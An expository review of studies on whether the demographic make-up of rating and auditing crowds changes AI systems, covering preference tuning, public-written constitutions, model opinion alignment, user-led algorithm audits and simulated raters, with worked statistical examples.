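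Existing ratings would allow a more direct test. Goyal and colleagues have published all 382,500 of their individual ratings and the pool each came from. Researchers could train 20 classifiers per pool on different draws of raters, apply the same cut-off to all of them, and check whether classifiers from different pools disagree more often than classifiers from the same pool.

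## Do language models tuned on different crowds behave differently?

Unlike a comment filter, which can only pass or reject what other people have written, a chatbot writes its own answers, so a change of raters could affect its tone, its politics or what it refuses to discuss. This makes the crowd's effect harder to measure, because two chatbots rarely word an answer the same way and somebody has to judge whether the differences matter.

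In the most direct test, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tuned copies of the same language models on different groups' ratings and compared the models' writing. The models differed by three to five points on a 100-point scale. Most of the other evidence cited on this question comes from comparisons that changed other things besides the raters, or that trained no model.

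### One set of replies, several crowds

The researchers recruited 1,095 people through Prolific, 563 of them in the United States and 525 in Germany. Each person read five prompts with a language model's reply to each, and rated every reply for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical gender bias. They used a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and gave 27,375 ratings in all.

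All the prompts concerned gender, and many were hostile. Ali and colleagues used an "uncensored" model, one without the usual safety filtering, to make sure that raters saw some offensive replies. They sometimes gave the model no instruction and sometimes told it to answer as a Republican voter, as a believer in patriarchy, as an empathetic person or with a focus on equality. This produced 1,761 pairs of prompts and replies, and about three people rated each pair.

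Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. If half of women agreed that a reply was toxic, about 45% of men would. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and Black raters had 44% higher odds than White raters. If half of liberals agreed that a reply was emotionally aware, about 56% of conservatives would, and if half of White raters agreed, about 59% of Black raters would. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five dimensions.

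These differences are modest, like those in earlier studies, and some may be flukes. The researchers estimated 70 demographic differences and found seven significant, when chance alone would produce three or four. Several of the seven had very small p-values, so they can't all be flukes, but the one for conservatives and emotional awareness (p = 0.010) might be. People within each group also disagreed a lot. Agreement about toxicity was 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

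### What the tuned models wrote

Ali and colleagues tuned the models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does without a separate reward model. It takes pairs of replies in which raters scored one higher than the other, and adjusts the language model itself. Each reply *y* gets a score that measures how much tuning has changed its probability:

*s*(*y*) = ln [ P(*y*) after tuning / P(*y*) before tuning ]

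Training then minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, using these scores instead of a reward model's. Before tuning, both scores are zero, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives the better reply a 50% chance of being preferred. If tuning doubles the probability of the better reply and halves the probability of the worse one, the scores differ by ln 4 and the chance rises to 80%.

The researchers made three comparisons, choosing dimensions on which the groups' ratings had differed. They tuned models on women's or men's ratings of toxicity, on liberals' or conservatives' ratings of emotional awareness, and on White or Black raters' ratings of emotional awareness. Both groups in a comparison supplied the same number of ratings. The researchers ran each comparison on uncensored versions of seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and pooled the results.

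Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the tuned models' replies. It rated each reply's toxicity on a continuous scale from 0 to 1 and its emotional awareness as either 0 or 1.

| Comparison | Dimension | Pooled difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative ratings | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.010 |
| White minus Black ratings | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.001 |
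| Female minus male ratings | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 |

The emotional awareness figures mean that about five more replies in every 100 counted as emotionally aware. The toxicity figure is a change in an average, so it could come from slightly milder language in many replies or from a few replies that were much less offensive.

The differences between groups appeared only on the dimension that the models were trained on. Models tuned on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ detectably in emotional awareness (p = 0.86), and models tuned on different political or racial groups' ratings of emotional awareness did not differ detectably in toxicity (p = 0.50 for politics and 0.88 for race). However, training on everyone's toxicity ratings also raised emotional awareness by 0.068, almost as much as the 0.083 gained by training on emotional awareness directly. What a model learns from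 the two dimensions seems to overlap a good deal, so a larger experiment might well find that the choice of group on one dimension also affects the other.

### Did the crowds' norms cause the difference?

The toxicity result is consistent with a simple explanation, that men object to less and so models tuned on their ratings write slightly more offensive replies. The emotional awareness result is harder to explain, because conservative and Black raters saw more emotional awareness in the replies they read, yet the models tuned on their ratings scored lower on it.

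Generous rating alone can't explain this, because DPO uses only which of two replies got the higher rating. But raters who give both mediocre and good replies the top rating leave the model less to learn from. The scoring standard could also be responsible. If GPT-4o-mini's scores match liberal and White raters' ideas of emotional awareness more closely, models tuned on those raters' judgments will look better, even if each crowd would prefer the model it trained. Ali and colleagues had two human experts check 50 replies, and the experts agreed with the automatic scores 85% of the time, but this doesn't show whose standard the scores reflect. Showing each model's replies to new raters from both groups would help settle that, just as testing classifiers on every crowd's labels does.

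As with the classifiers trained on Wikipedia comments, the small p-values are weak evidence that new raters would have produced the same result, because all seven models learned from the same ratings. General-knowledge tests give a rough idea of how much chance affects the tuning of a single model, since presumably neither crowd's ratings taught general knowledge. On 1,000 questions, the version tuned on White raters' judgments scored 2.6 points higher than the version tuned on Black raters' judgments for one model and 2.9 points lower for another. Averaged over all seven models, the gap was only 0.2 points, so chance effects in tuning individual models mostly cancel out in the pooled figures. The effect of an unusual sample of raters would not cancel out, because it would be present in all seven models.

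The crowds also judged only partly the same replies. Each person saw five, drawn at random, so Black raters supplied at most 690 ratings for each dimension. An equally large random sample of White raters' judgments would cover only about a third of the replies that Black raters judged. For women and men, who were much more numerous, the overlap would be about three-quarters. The gender comparison is therefore the least confounded of the three. The experiment also did not compare models tuned on two random samples of raters from the same group.

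It is also unclear how much of this would carry over to a commercial chatbot. Uncensored models start out very toxic, so raters' feedback can reduce their toxicity a lot. In a chatbot that almost never insults anyone, a difference between men's and women's standards could affect the toxicity score less, though it might appear in subtler ways.

### Technical choices mattered more

The same experiments also varied how the researchers recorded and combined the ratings. The table compares these effects with the effect of gender. Each figure is a difference in average toxicity, and the last comparison uses models trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together.

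| Change in training | Difference in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | −0.035 |
| Five-point scale instead of two-point | −0.044 |
| Every rating instead of a majority vote | −0.084 |
| DPO instead of GRPO | −0.139 |

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model write several answers to a prompt and rewards those that score above the average for that set. Training on every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with the untuned model, and the gap between women and men was about a seventh of that reduction. A developer who worried only about the mix of raters could easily overlook choices that matter more.

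Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting discards it. Their results give this some support, but they are weaker evidence against majority voting than they appear. With about three raters and five possible ratings, votes often tie, and the researchers broke ties at random. Their majority vote must often have amounted to picking one person's rating, and it did hardly better than always doing that (a reduction of 0.158 against 0.146). A vote among 20 raters might do much better.

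Averaging each reply's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.229, nearly as much as keeping every rating. Averaging leaves one label per reply, as a majority vote does, so the number of labels can't be the main reason that voting did badly. The worst method kept only the replies whose raters all agreed, and it lowered toxicity by only 0.039. This was probably because it had too little data, since raters disagreed about 85% of the 1,761 replies, leaving around 260.

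The scale comparison has a similar problem. The researchers made all the two-point ratings by converting the five-point ratings and dropping the neutral ones, so the two-point models also had less data.

### When the answers are too alike

A crowd can influence a model only through the answers it is given to judge. Ali and colleagues varied those answers by telling their model to write from different perspectives. Developers who ask one model for two drafts without such instructions may get nearly identical ones.

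*Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, compared 21 language models with about 15,000 people in five countries. According to Ali and colleagues' summary, the models' preferences varied significantly less than the people's, which limits the range of preferences that a dataset built from the models' answers can express. The paper introduced a dataset called Community Alignment to address this problem.

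The recruiter's chatbot shows why. Suppose it mentions an applicant's looks in a share *a* of its drafts. The chance that two independent drafts differ in this respect is

2*a*(1 − *a*)

If *a* is 50%, half of all comparisons involve one draft with the remark and one without. If *a* is 1%, only about 2% do. In the other 98%, either both drafts contain the remark or neither does, so the remark's effect on the score cancels out in the Bradley–Terry formula. The model would learn nothing about the remark from those comparisons even if the developer replaced every rater.

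Two hundred comparisons might be enough for a model to learn a simple preference that applies everywhere, but probably not to learn that raters accept the remark for modelling jobs but not for accounting, or that raters in one country mind it more than those in another. And if the model never mentions looks, it can't learn anything about the subject from comparisons, however diverse the crowd is.

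*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence of this effect from live conversations between people and chatbots. In the opening turn, up to four different models answered the same prompt. In later turns, people compared two answers from the model they had rated highest. These answers were more alike in style and content than the opening ones, and people gave them closer ratings.

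Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to sample more varied answers. If raters chose between nearly identical answers, an experiment that finds no difference between crowds can't show that their norms were the same, or that a model would have ignored those norms.

### Choosing a model without training one

PRISM also contains ratings by 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, of answers from 21 existing models. People rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which was recorded as a score from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. Kirk and colleagues use the data to study whether people prefer different models, and how the choice of raters affects the welfare of the people who then have to use the model those raters prefer.

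Models don't learn anything from a test in which raters only compare them. Changing the raters can change which model wins, but it doesn't change what the models write. Developers do make choices this way, for example by releasing the version of a chatbot that raters like best, so the crowd can affect which version people use even if it has no influence on training.

In an invented example, group A gives model X an average rating of 70 and model Y 64, while group B gives X 60 and Y 68. If A supplies a share *p* of the ratings, X has the higher overall average when 6*p* > 8(1 − *p*), or when *p* is more than about 57%. Suppose the public is evenly split but a developer's crowd is 60% A. The developer releases X, which the public rates 65 on average, although Y would have averaged 66. This one-point difference hides a larger loss for group B, which rates X eight points below Y.

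PRISM is useful here partly because it includes samples matched to the census in the United Kingdom and the United States by age, ethnicity and gender. Overall, its participants are still disproportionately White, Western and educated, and all speak English. The models were also told to answer in 50 words or fewer, so the ratings may not predict which model people would choose for longer work.

A more basic difficulty is that people wrote their own prompts. The researchers encouraged them to raise topics that reflected their values or that people in their community disagreed about. People of many backgrounds wrote prompts on every topic, but some groups raised certain topics significantly more often than others did. A group that prefers model X may have different standards, or it may have asked about things that X handles well. The ratings are still useful for choosing a model, because people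 will presumably ask about the same things when they use it, but they are less useful for isolating norms.

Participants disagreed about how important it was for a model to reflect their own values. Before the conversations, they rated the importance of this and other qualities from 0 to 100. The ratings for reflecting their values averaged 54 and were spread widely above and below that, while factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged 86 to 89.

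### A public writes the rules

People can write the principles a model should follow instead of rating its answers. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried this with 1,002 US adults. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and geography, but not necessarily by race, which the survey company's tools did not cover. The researchers also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

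Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, such as "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible". Each participant had to vote on at least 30 statements, or all of them if there were fewer, before adding any. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and demands that training on principles couldn't meet (such as reporting illegal activity), which left 275 statements.

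To choose among these, Huang and colleagues sorted participants by how they had voted, which gave two opinion groups. They then calculated each statement's "group-aware consensus" by multiplying the estimated shares of each group that agreed with it:

consensus = P(agree in group 1) × P(agree in group 2)

The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the constitution Anthropic was using for its Claude models. The resulting cut-off score was 0.723, which a statement could reach with 85% agreement in both groups.

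This rule limits the influence of the crowd's make-up because the formula ignores group sizes. Suppose 95% of one group and 75% of the other support a statement. If the more supportive group makes up 65% of the crowd, 88% of participants agree, and if it makes up 35%, 82% do. In both cases the statement's consensus score is 0.71, just below the cutoff. A different crowd could still change the result if it split into different opinion groups. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which matters for its legitimacy, but a statement with only a bare majority would have fallen far short of the cutoff for the constitution.

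The team merged similar statements into principles, then tuned one model on the resulting public constitution and another on Anthropic's. They used Constitutional AI, in which a language model does much of the raters' work by judging answers against written principles. They left the training procedure unchanged, and kept the number of ideas in the two constitutions equal partly so that the models would be comparable.

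The two models performed about equally on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and on evaluations of helpfulness and harmlessness. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a stereotype test. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the other model refused to answer.

Different principles apparently led to somewhat different behaviour, but this comparison is far from a test of crowd composition because it set a public's principles against a company's rather than another public's. The constitutions also differed in form, since the researchers removed repeated ideas from the public one, while Anthropic's repeated some (the word "harmless" appears six times). The researchers tuned only one model per constitution, so part of the difference in behaviour may be chance.

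Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of how closely a model follows its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on designing constitutions, also notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow specific principles. The lower bias is consistent with the public's wishes, but no one can trace it to a particular statement that participants supported.

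### OpenAI's models before and after tuning

Some older evidence seems to show raters pulling a model to the political left. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys to nine language models, which are now several generations out of date. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers with the answers of 60 groups of Americans.

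For each question, the researchers measured how far they would have to move a model's probabilities along the answer scale to match a group's answers (the Wasserstein distance, *W*). If there are *N* possible answers, the match is

1 − *W* / (*N* − 1)

A score of 1 means the two distributions are identical. The table shows average scores for davinci, an OpenAI model trained only on text from the internet, and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI also tuned with human feedback.

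| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 0.795 | 0.700 |
| Aged 65 or over | 0.770 | 0.698 |
| Less than high school | 0.801 | 0.684 |
| Postgraduate degree | 0.775 | 0.716 |

The base model, davinci, matched very conservative people slightly better than very liberal ones, and the tuned model, text-davinci-003, reversed this. The reversal was larger when the researchers shuffled the order of the answers. Davinci then scored 0.792 for very conservative people and 0.777 for very liberal people, while text-davinci-003 scored 0.639 and 0.703. But the tuned model matched both groups worse than the base model did, and its match with conservatives fell more.

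Part of the reason is that the tuned model typically put over 99% of its probability on one answer. Suppose a group splits 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question. A model that gives each answer a 50% chance scores 0.9, while one that puts all its probability on the majority answer scores 0.6. Santurkar and colleagues found that on contentious topics text-davinci-003 came close to the most common answers of liberals and moderates, as if everyone in those groups agreed, though on religion it matched conservatives best.

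This shift may not be due to the raters. The groups that OpenAI's tuned models matched best did resemble the crowdworkers OpenAI had described for an earlier project, who were mostly young and college-educated. But OpenAI changed several things between the two models. It built text-davinci-003 as an improvement on text-davinci-002, which started from a different base model, code-davinci-002. Tuning also involved answers that people wrote for the model to imitate, and whatever instructions OpenAI gave its workers. And the people who trained the commercial models may not have been the ones OpenAI described, as Santurkar and colleagues point out.

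The age figures also fit poorly with the explanation that the model took on its raters' opinions. The workforce OpenAI described had almost nobody aged 65 or over, so tuning should have widened the gap between young and old, but the gap shrank from 0.025 to 0.002. The education figures do fit, since the tuned model matched postgraduates better than people who had not finished high school, the reverse of the base model. Perhaps the raters' education influenced the model and their age didn't, but instructions to be polite and harmless could also have moved it towards the views of educated liberals, regardless of who the raters were.

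Survey answers may not reveal much about a chatbot's longer answers. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, asked models to choose between opposing views in survey questions, then told them to write statements as people who held those views. Models expressed the view they had chosen more reliably than the opposing one only 51.5% of the time, barely better than chance. A shift of a few hundredths on multiple-choice questions is therefore a poor guide to what a recruiter would read in a summary. The result doesn't show that text-davinci-003 had no political slant in conversation, because writing in character isn't the same as answering an ordinary user.

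## Does a diverse crowd audit a system better?

A crowd can also change a system that never trains on the crowd's judgments, by auditing the system and persuading someone to act. Researchers often recommend diverse auditors, but whether diversity helps depends on the task. If an image tagger calls some job applicants "good-looking", for example, someone first has to notice. People then have to judge how harmful this is, and the vendor has to decide whether to investigate it before the tagger's other faults. A diverse crowd probably helps most with noticing, because one person who spots a problem can be enough.

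### Noticing a problem

*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes how ordinary users detect, question or try to understand a system's harmful behaviour while using it. In one case, a man posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter, and the site's automatic cropping cut the colleague out. Other users then tested their own pictures and posted evidence for and against the idea that the software favoured white faces. Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before using it.

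Formal audits can miss problems because the auditors don't know where to look, or because people use the system in ways nobody anticipated. Shen and colleagues describe a product team that spent many months reducing gender and racial bias in its image-captioning software. After the release, the team learned that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". One Muslim or Jewish auditor might have caught this if the test images had included a mosque or a synagogue.

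Hiring a crowd doesn't necessarily bring in this kind of knowledge. Crowdworkers may not resemble the system's users, and they usually work alone on small tasks that someone else designed. Everyday auditors, by contrast, choose what to test and often build on each other's findings. Shen and colleagues suggest that everyday auditing works best when people with diverse experiences discuss what they find, but they didn't test this.

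Their evidence is 15 cases that they already knew about or found by searching the news and social media. Such a search mostly finds audits that attracted attention, so it can't show how many problems users overlooked or how often they raised false alarms. Several of the cases also began with one expert. Sweeney, a professor of government and technology, investigated online advertising after an advert linked her own name to an arrest record. Her case shows that it can matter who the auditor is, but she didn't need a crowd to notice the problem.

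Some evidence suggests that people's backgrounds affect what they notice. In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) found that people's earlier exposure to bias strongly affected which kinds they could identify. However, in *Investigating What Factors Influence Users’ Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination*, Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues (2024) describe the existing evidence as initial, qualitative and based on small samples.

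Better tools may help auditors whatever their background. In a three-week study, 45 people audited Stable Diffusion, an open-source image generator, using WeAudit, Deng and colleagues' tool for investigating, discussing and reporting harms. The study evaluated the tool, so we can't tell from it whether 45 people from varied backgrounds find more harms than 45 people from similar backgrounds.

### More people, or different people?

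A single auditor can miss many of the groups that an AI system might harm. In *Beyond Bias Detection*, 110 people recruited through Prolific each assessed up to three of 13 government uses of AI, such as allocating public housing and detecting immigration fraud. They chose from a list the groups that each system might harm, and the researchers compared these choices with their own. On average, participants picked 52% of the groups that the researchers expected. They picked race or ethnicity at least 86% of the time when it was relevant, but gender only 50% of the time and parental status only 29%.

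Adding auditors helps with this even if they are all alike. If each auditor has an independent 29% chance of thinking of parents, the chance that at least one of five does is

1 − (1 − 0.29)⁵ ≈ 82%

Diversity adds a further benefit only if different people overlook different things. Suppose that 30% of women and 2% of men would notice one of a tagger's faults, and that the figures are reversed for a second fault. The table shows the chance that at least one person in a crowd of 20 notices each fault.

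| Crowd | First fault | Second fault |
|---|---|---|
| 20 women | 99.9% | 33% |
| 20 men | 33% | 99.9% |
| 10 women and 10 men | 98% | 98% |

The mixed crowd would very probably find both faults, while either of the other crowds would probably miss one. But this depends on each fault being almost invisible to one group. If 20% of men noticed the first fault instead of 2%, a crowd of 20 men would find it 99% of the time. Earlier studies of offensiveness and harm found mostly modest differences between groups. If differences in noticing are similar, a large enough crowd from almost any group would find most problems, and the case for diversity depends on exceptions like the mislabelled mosques.

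It also depends on following up reports made by only one person. In the mixed crowd, only about 16% of people would notice each fault, so a majority vote would dismiss both. But following up every report means checking more false alarms. If each auditor has a 5% chance of raising a particular false alarm, the chance that at least one of 20 raises it is 64%.

### Auditing a filter against one's own view

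A comment filter makes far more decisions than one person can review, which makes it hard for an ordinary user to show that a problem is systematic. Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022), in *End-User Audits*, built a tool called IndieLabel to get around this. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), an article from the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes how an audit of the toxicity filter Perspective works:

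1. The user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The comments cover the whole range, with extra ones near the border between toxic and non-toxic.
2. In about 30 seconds, the tool trains a model that predicts how this user would rate the other comments in a large dataset.
3. The user picks a topic, and the tool shows where Perspective's scores differ from the predicted ratings.
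4. The user looks through the examples, selects some for the developer and explains what is wrong with them.

The second step uses collaborative filtering, which is trained on individual people's ratings and predicts one person's ratings from those of people with similar tastes. If people who agreed with the user about the first 20 comments also found another comment toxic, the model will tend to predict that the user would too. The model doesn't need the user's gender or race, which fits Orlikowski and colleagues' finding that such information adds little once a model has about 20 of a person's judgments. The predictions are presumably worst for people whose views were rare among the original raters, and an audit may need to hear from those same people.

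Lam and colleagues tested IndieLabel with 17 people who had no technical background. The participants found problems that formal audits had already identified and others that had received less attention. For example, Perspective missed veiled forms of hate and flagged slurs that the targeted communities now use themselves. Because earlier auditors hadn't used the same tool, we can't tell how much of this came from the participants' experiences and how much from IndieLabel.

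The participants didn't always agree about what the filter should do. According to Stanford HAI, some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when it was used as an insult, while others thought it had no place in their community. A developer who hears from both groups learns that they disagree, but still has to decide which rule to adopt.

Lam, Pan and colleagues later announced a public prototype in *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*. Anyone can use the tool, which removes the need to recruit a crowd but leaves its make-up uncontrolled. If most of the volunteers come from one online community, the reports will mostly reflect what that community cares about.

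### How harmful is it?

Once someone has found a problem, changing the crowd can change how serious it appears. Kingsley and colleagues had 2,179 people in the United States each rate how harmful the bias was in four sets of image search results, on a seven-point scale. Three sets were cases that earlier work had identified as biased, and the fourth showed only trees or flowers.

People who experienced discrimination more often in everyday life gave higher harm ratings to all three kinds of biased results, after the researchers accounted for demographics, social connections and knowledge. Their odds of giving a higher rating were 1.26 to 1.48 times as high. If half of those with less experience of discrimination gave at least a certain rating, about 56 to 60% of those with more would. The researchers sorted people into low, moderate and high levels of discrimination but report only one coefficient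 per model, so it isn't clear which difference in level these odds correspond to. Two of the three published confidence intervals are noticeably not centred on their estimates, which may be a misprint, but all three exclude zero.

Demographic differences were larger in some cases. The table shows the percentage of each group who rated the results as somewhat, very or totally harmful, without adjusting for other factors. Each participant saw one of the two searches in each column. "Marginalised" is the researchers' term.

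| Participants | "Professor style" or "doctor" (only men) | "Weddings" or "romantic couples" (only heterosexual couples) | "Babies" or "CEO" (only white people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginalised gender | 69% | 42% | 75% |
| Other participants | 45% | 24% | 56% |
| Marginalised sexual orientation | 67% | 47% | 76% |
| Other participants | 57% | 28% | 62% |
| Marginalised race | 55% | 28% | 63% |
| Other participants | 62% | 35% | 66% |

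People of marginalised genders or sexual orientations rated all three sets of results as more harmful than other participants did, even when the bias wasn't mainly against their own group. Participants with friends or relatives from these groups also tended to give higher ratings. Participants of marginalised races, however, rated the all-heterosexual results as slightly less harmful than other participants did, and there was no significant difference for the other two sets. Kingsley and colleagues are unsure why, but they speculate that growing media coverage of discrimination has made people of all races more sensitive to it. Combining several races into one category could also have hidden differences between them.

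Even gaps of about 20 points wouldn't often change a majority verdict here. If the crowd voted on whether each kind of result is at least somewhat harmful, most people of every gender would say yes to the "babies" or "CEO" results and no to the "weddings" or "romantic couples" results. The verdict on "professor style" or "doctor" would change only if people of marginalised genders made up less than about a fifth of the crowd. The crowd's gender mix would matter more if a developer ranked faults by average harm score.

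Kingsley and colleagues suggest recruiting people who have experienced discrimination, along with others who give higher harm ratings, as "allies" who could take some of the burden of auditing off marginalised groups. This seems sensible if the main worry is overlooking a harm. But it treats a higher rating as a better one, and there is no independent standard for how harmful a page of male doctors is. An auditor who rated everything "totally harmful" would be ideal by this measure. The researchers' three models covered only the biased results, so they don't show whether the same people also rated the trees and flowers as more harmful. If those people did, the difference might be in how people use the scale.

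The participants' explanations are more useful for separating perception from judgment. The researchers read 108 explanations from people who thought the results weren't harmful. In 31, people thought the results were diverse enough, often because they had looked only at race. In another 47, people judged the search engine as a piece of technology that had returned relevant pictures, and in ten they said the results reflected society as it is. If someone hasn't noticed that all the doctors are men, another auditor can point it out, but adding auditors won't settle a disagreement about whether a search engine should mirror society.

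*Beyond Bias Detection* reports a different result. Its participants rated how risky a mistake by each government system would be, from 1 to 5. None of the demographic variables (gender, age, income, education and minority status) was significantly associated with the ratings. Ratings varied more by system, averaging 4.33 for immigration fraud detection, for example, and 3.20 for optimising renewable energy production. They also rose somewhat with the research team's own assessments of severity, which suggests that people weren't answering arbitrarily.

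The study was too small to rule out modest demographic differences. About 37% of the variation in ratings came from stable differences between individuals, so three ratings from one person carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Even if the 110 people were split into two equal groups, the study would reliably detect only gaps of about 0.4 points or more on the five-point scale. The gender gap in DIVE, the large study of AI-generated pictures, would be less than half that size here.

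The preparation may also have made participants more alike. They watched a video about AI bias, and the researchers removed anyone who got either of two questions about it wrong. The rest then read a worked example featuring Eric, a compassionate social worker concerned about housing and jobs. The researchers acknowledge that this example may have nudged people towards thinking about social equity.

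### Which problem comes first?

When an audit finds hundreds of problems, the developer has to decide which to address first. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, asked a crowd to help set those priorities. They had a language model, GPT-5.4, play people of different races, gender identities and political views, with 20 personas per group, and choose between two actions in everyday situations. The crowd audited these personas, whereas simulated raters take the place of a crowd. The researchers found 506 cases in which the groups' choices differed significantly. They were searching for such cases and rewrote scenarios that showed no difference, so the number doesn't show how common the bias is.

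The crowd of 500 adults in the United States judged 306 of these cases. They made 8,010 choices, each time picking which of two cases more deserved a review. In the highest-ranked case, which was about waiting for a job interview, 13 of the 20 Pacific Islander personas joined the other applicants' conversation, while all the white and Asian personas sat apart. The lowest-ranked case was about whether to read a child an extra page at bedtime.

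Participants hardly agreed. On pairs that many people judged, two participants picked the same case 52.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If a share *q* of people prefer one case, two of them agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², so 52.9% agreement corresponds to a split of about 62 to 38. Five people voting on such a pair would pick the more popular case only about 72% of the time. The full crowd did better. Its choices ranked 70 cases significantly above or below average, compared with about 17 when the researchers shuffled the choices.

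Several things affected a case's priority:

- Participants gave more priority to cases in which every persona in some group made the same choice. The estimated effect means that people would pick such a case over an otherwise similar one about 59% of the time.
- They also gave more priority to cases with higher stakes, such as those about health. In their explanations, some favoured situations that affect nearly everyone, such as meals.
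- The size of the difference between groups mattered only in cases about politics.
- The area of life, such as work or shopping, explained only 6.4% of the variation in priority.

The written explanations show how a stereotype can escape scrutiny. Participants often considered whether the personas' behaviour was realistic, and tended to dismiss a case if it seemed so. In one case, 16 of the 20 female personas set off an outdoor siren when a stranger tried the front door handle, compared with three of the 20 male personas. One participant objected that this made women look scared, while another thought it fitted how women would behave. When male personas called caregivers more often than female ones did, a participant doubted the numbers because "Women are more attentive to children's needs for sure".

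It's less clear how much this affected the crowd's ranking. Only 13 of the 451 explanations (from eight people) used a stereotype to defend a result, and nine (from seven people) rejected a result because it contradicted one. The siren case ranked 29th out of 306 despite involving a familiar stereotype about women. But cases about gender identity got the lowest priority overall, including one in which all 20 non-binary personas chose to write their own name tags. Alexander and colleagues say their results don't establish why, and name tags are also low-stakes.

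The study reports no comparison between groups of participants, so we can't tell from it whether women or non-binary people would have ranked the gender cases higher. The data might still be enough to check whether conservatives give cases about race or gender less priority than liberals do. Conservatives made up 23% of the participants and so saw most cases only about a dozen times, too few for a reliable ranking of their own, but they made roughly 1,800 choices in total.

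Noticing a harm and giving it priority may also be different skills. In *Beyond Bias Detection*, participants named veterans and parents as at risk more often than they chose them as the group developers should focus on, and did the reverse for poorer people. These differences are weak evidence, because all the standardised residuals (a measure of how far a count is from what chance would produce) were below the usual threshold of about 2.

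### What a fair comparison would need

The two 2026 studies give nearly opposite advice. Alexander and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers must come from diverse backgrounds to avoid reinforcing stereotypes. *Beyond Bias Detection* recommends helping people deliberate about how shared principles apply in each setting, instead of seeking demographic representation. Neither study's results support its advice much. The crowd that ranked the agents' biases was already fairly mixed, and some of its members still defended stereotypes. The case against demographic representation is based largely on finding no differences among 110 people.

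A direct test would compare mixed crowds with crowds of the same size drawn from a single group. Everyone would audit the same system with the same tool, time and pay. The test should include a separate crowd from each of several groups, because a mixed crowd that does better than twenty young white men might still do worse than twenty people from the group that the system harms. Researchers would also have to decide what kind of diversity to test, since Kingsley and colleagues' results suggest that experience of discrimination matters as well as demographics.

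To test how well each crowd finds problems, the researchers could plant known faults in the system and count how many each crowd reports. They wouldn't need another crowd to decide which reports are genuine, but whoever chose the faults would also decide which kinds of knowledge help a crowd score well. Planted faults can't show how well a crowd judges severity, because people may disagree about how bad a fault is even when they all know it's there. The researchers could check whether a crowd's ratings match those of the people affected, but a mixed crowd that failed this test might just have given more weight to other people's interests.

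One crowd of each kind would not be enough, since two mixed crowds will also find different numbers of faults. Suppose mixed crowds find 12 planted faults on average and single-group crowds find 10, with a standard deviation of 3 among crowds of the same kind. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about

2 × 3² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (12 − 10)² ≈ 35

crowds of each kind, or 1,400 people if each crowd has 20 members. If auditors work alone, a cheaper approach is to recruit a few hundred people and sort them into many different mixed and single-group crowds afterwards. The same people would then appear in many crowds, so the results would be less certain than the number of crowds suggests. This shortcut also wouldn't work for audits in which people discuss what they find, because the discussion depends on who was actually in the group.

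## Can simulated raters stand in for a diverse crowd?

Recruiting enough people from each of several groups is expensive. It is sometimes impossible to recruit raters from small groups or with particular combinations of characteristics, according to *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026). A developer may be tempted to simulate raters instead, by giving a language model a demographic profile, such as "a Black woman aged 30 to 34 with a college degree", and asking how that person would judge the tag "good-looking" in a hiring tool. A language model used in this way is a simulated rater. Simulated raters cost very little, and the developer can create as many as the crowd needs.

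Simulated raters can roughly estimate a large group's average opinion. They are much less reliable at reproducing the differences between groups, and a developer who cares about the crowd's make-up needs those differences.

### Whom a model resembles without a profile

A model with no profile is not a neutral rater. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) compared 23 models of 4 to 70 billion parameters with 971 people in the United States. The people had rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of work emails and the intimacy of tweets, each on a five-point scale. For each text, the researchers compared the probability a model gave to each rating with each group's ratings, using the same 0-to-1 match score as Santurkar and colleagues.

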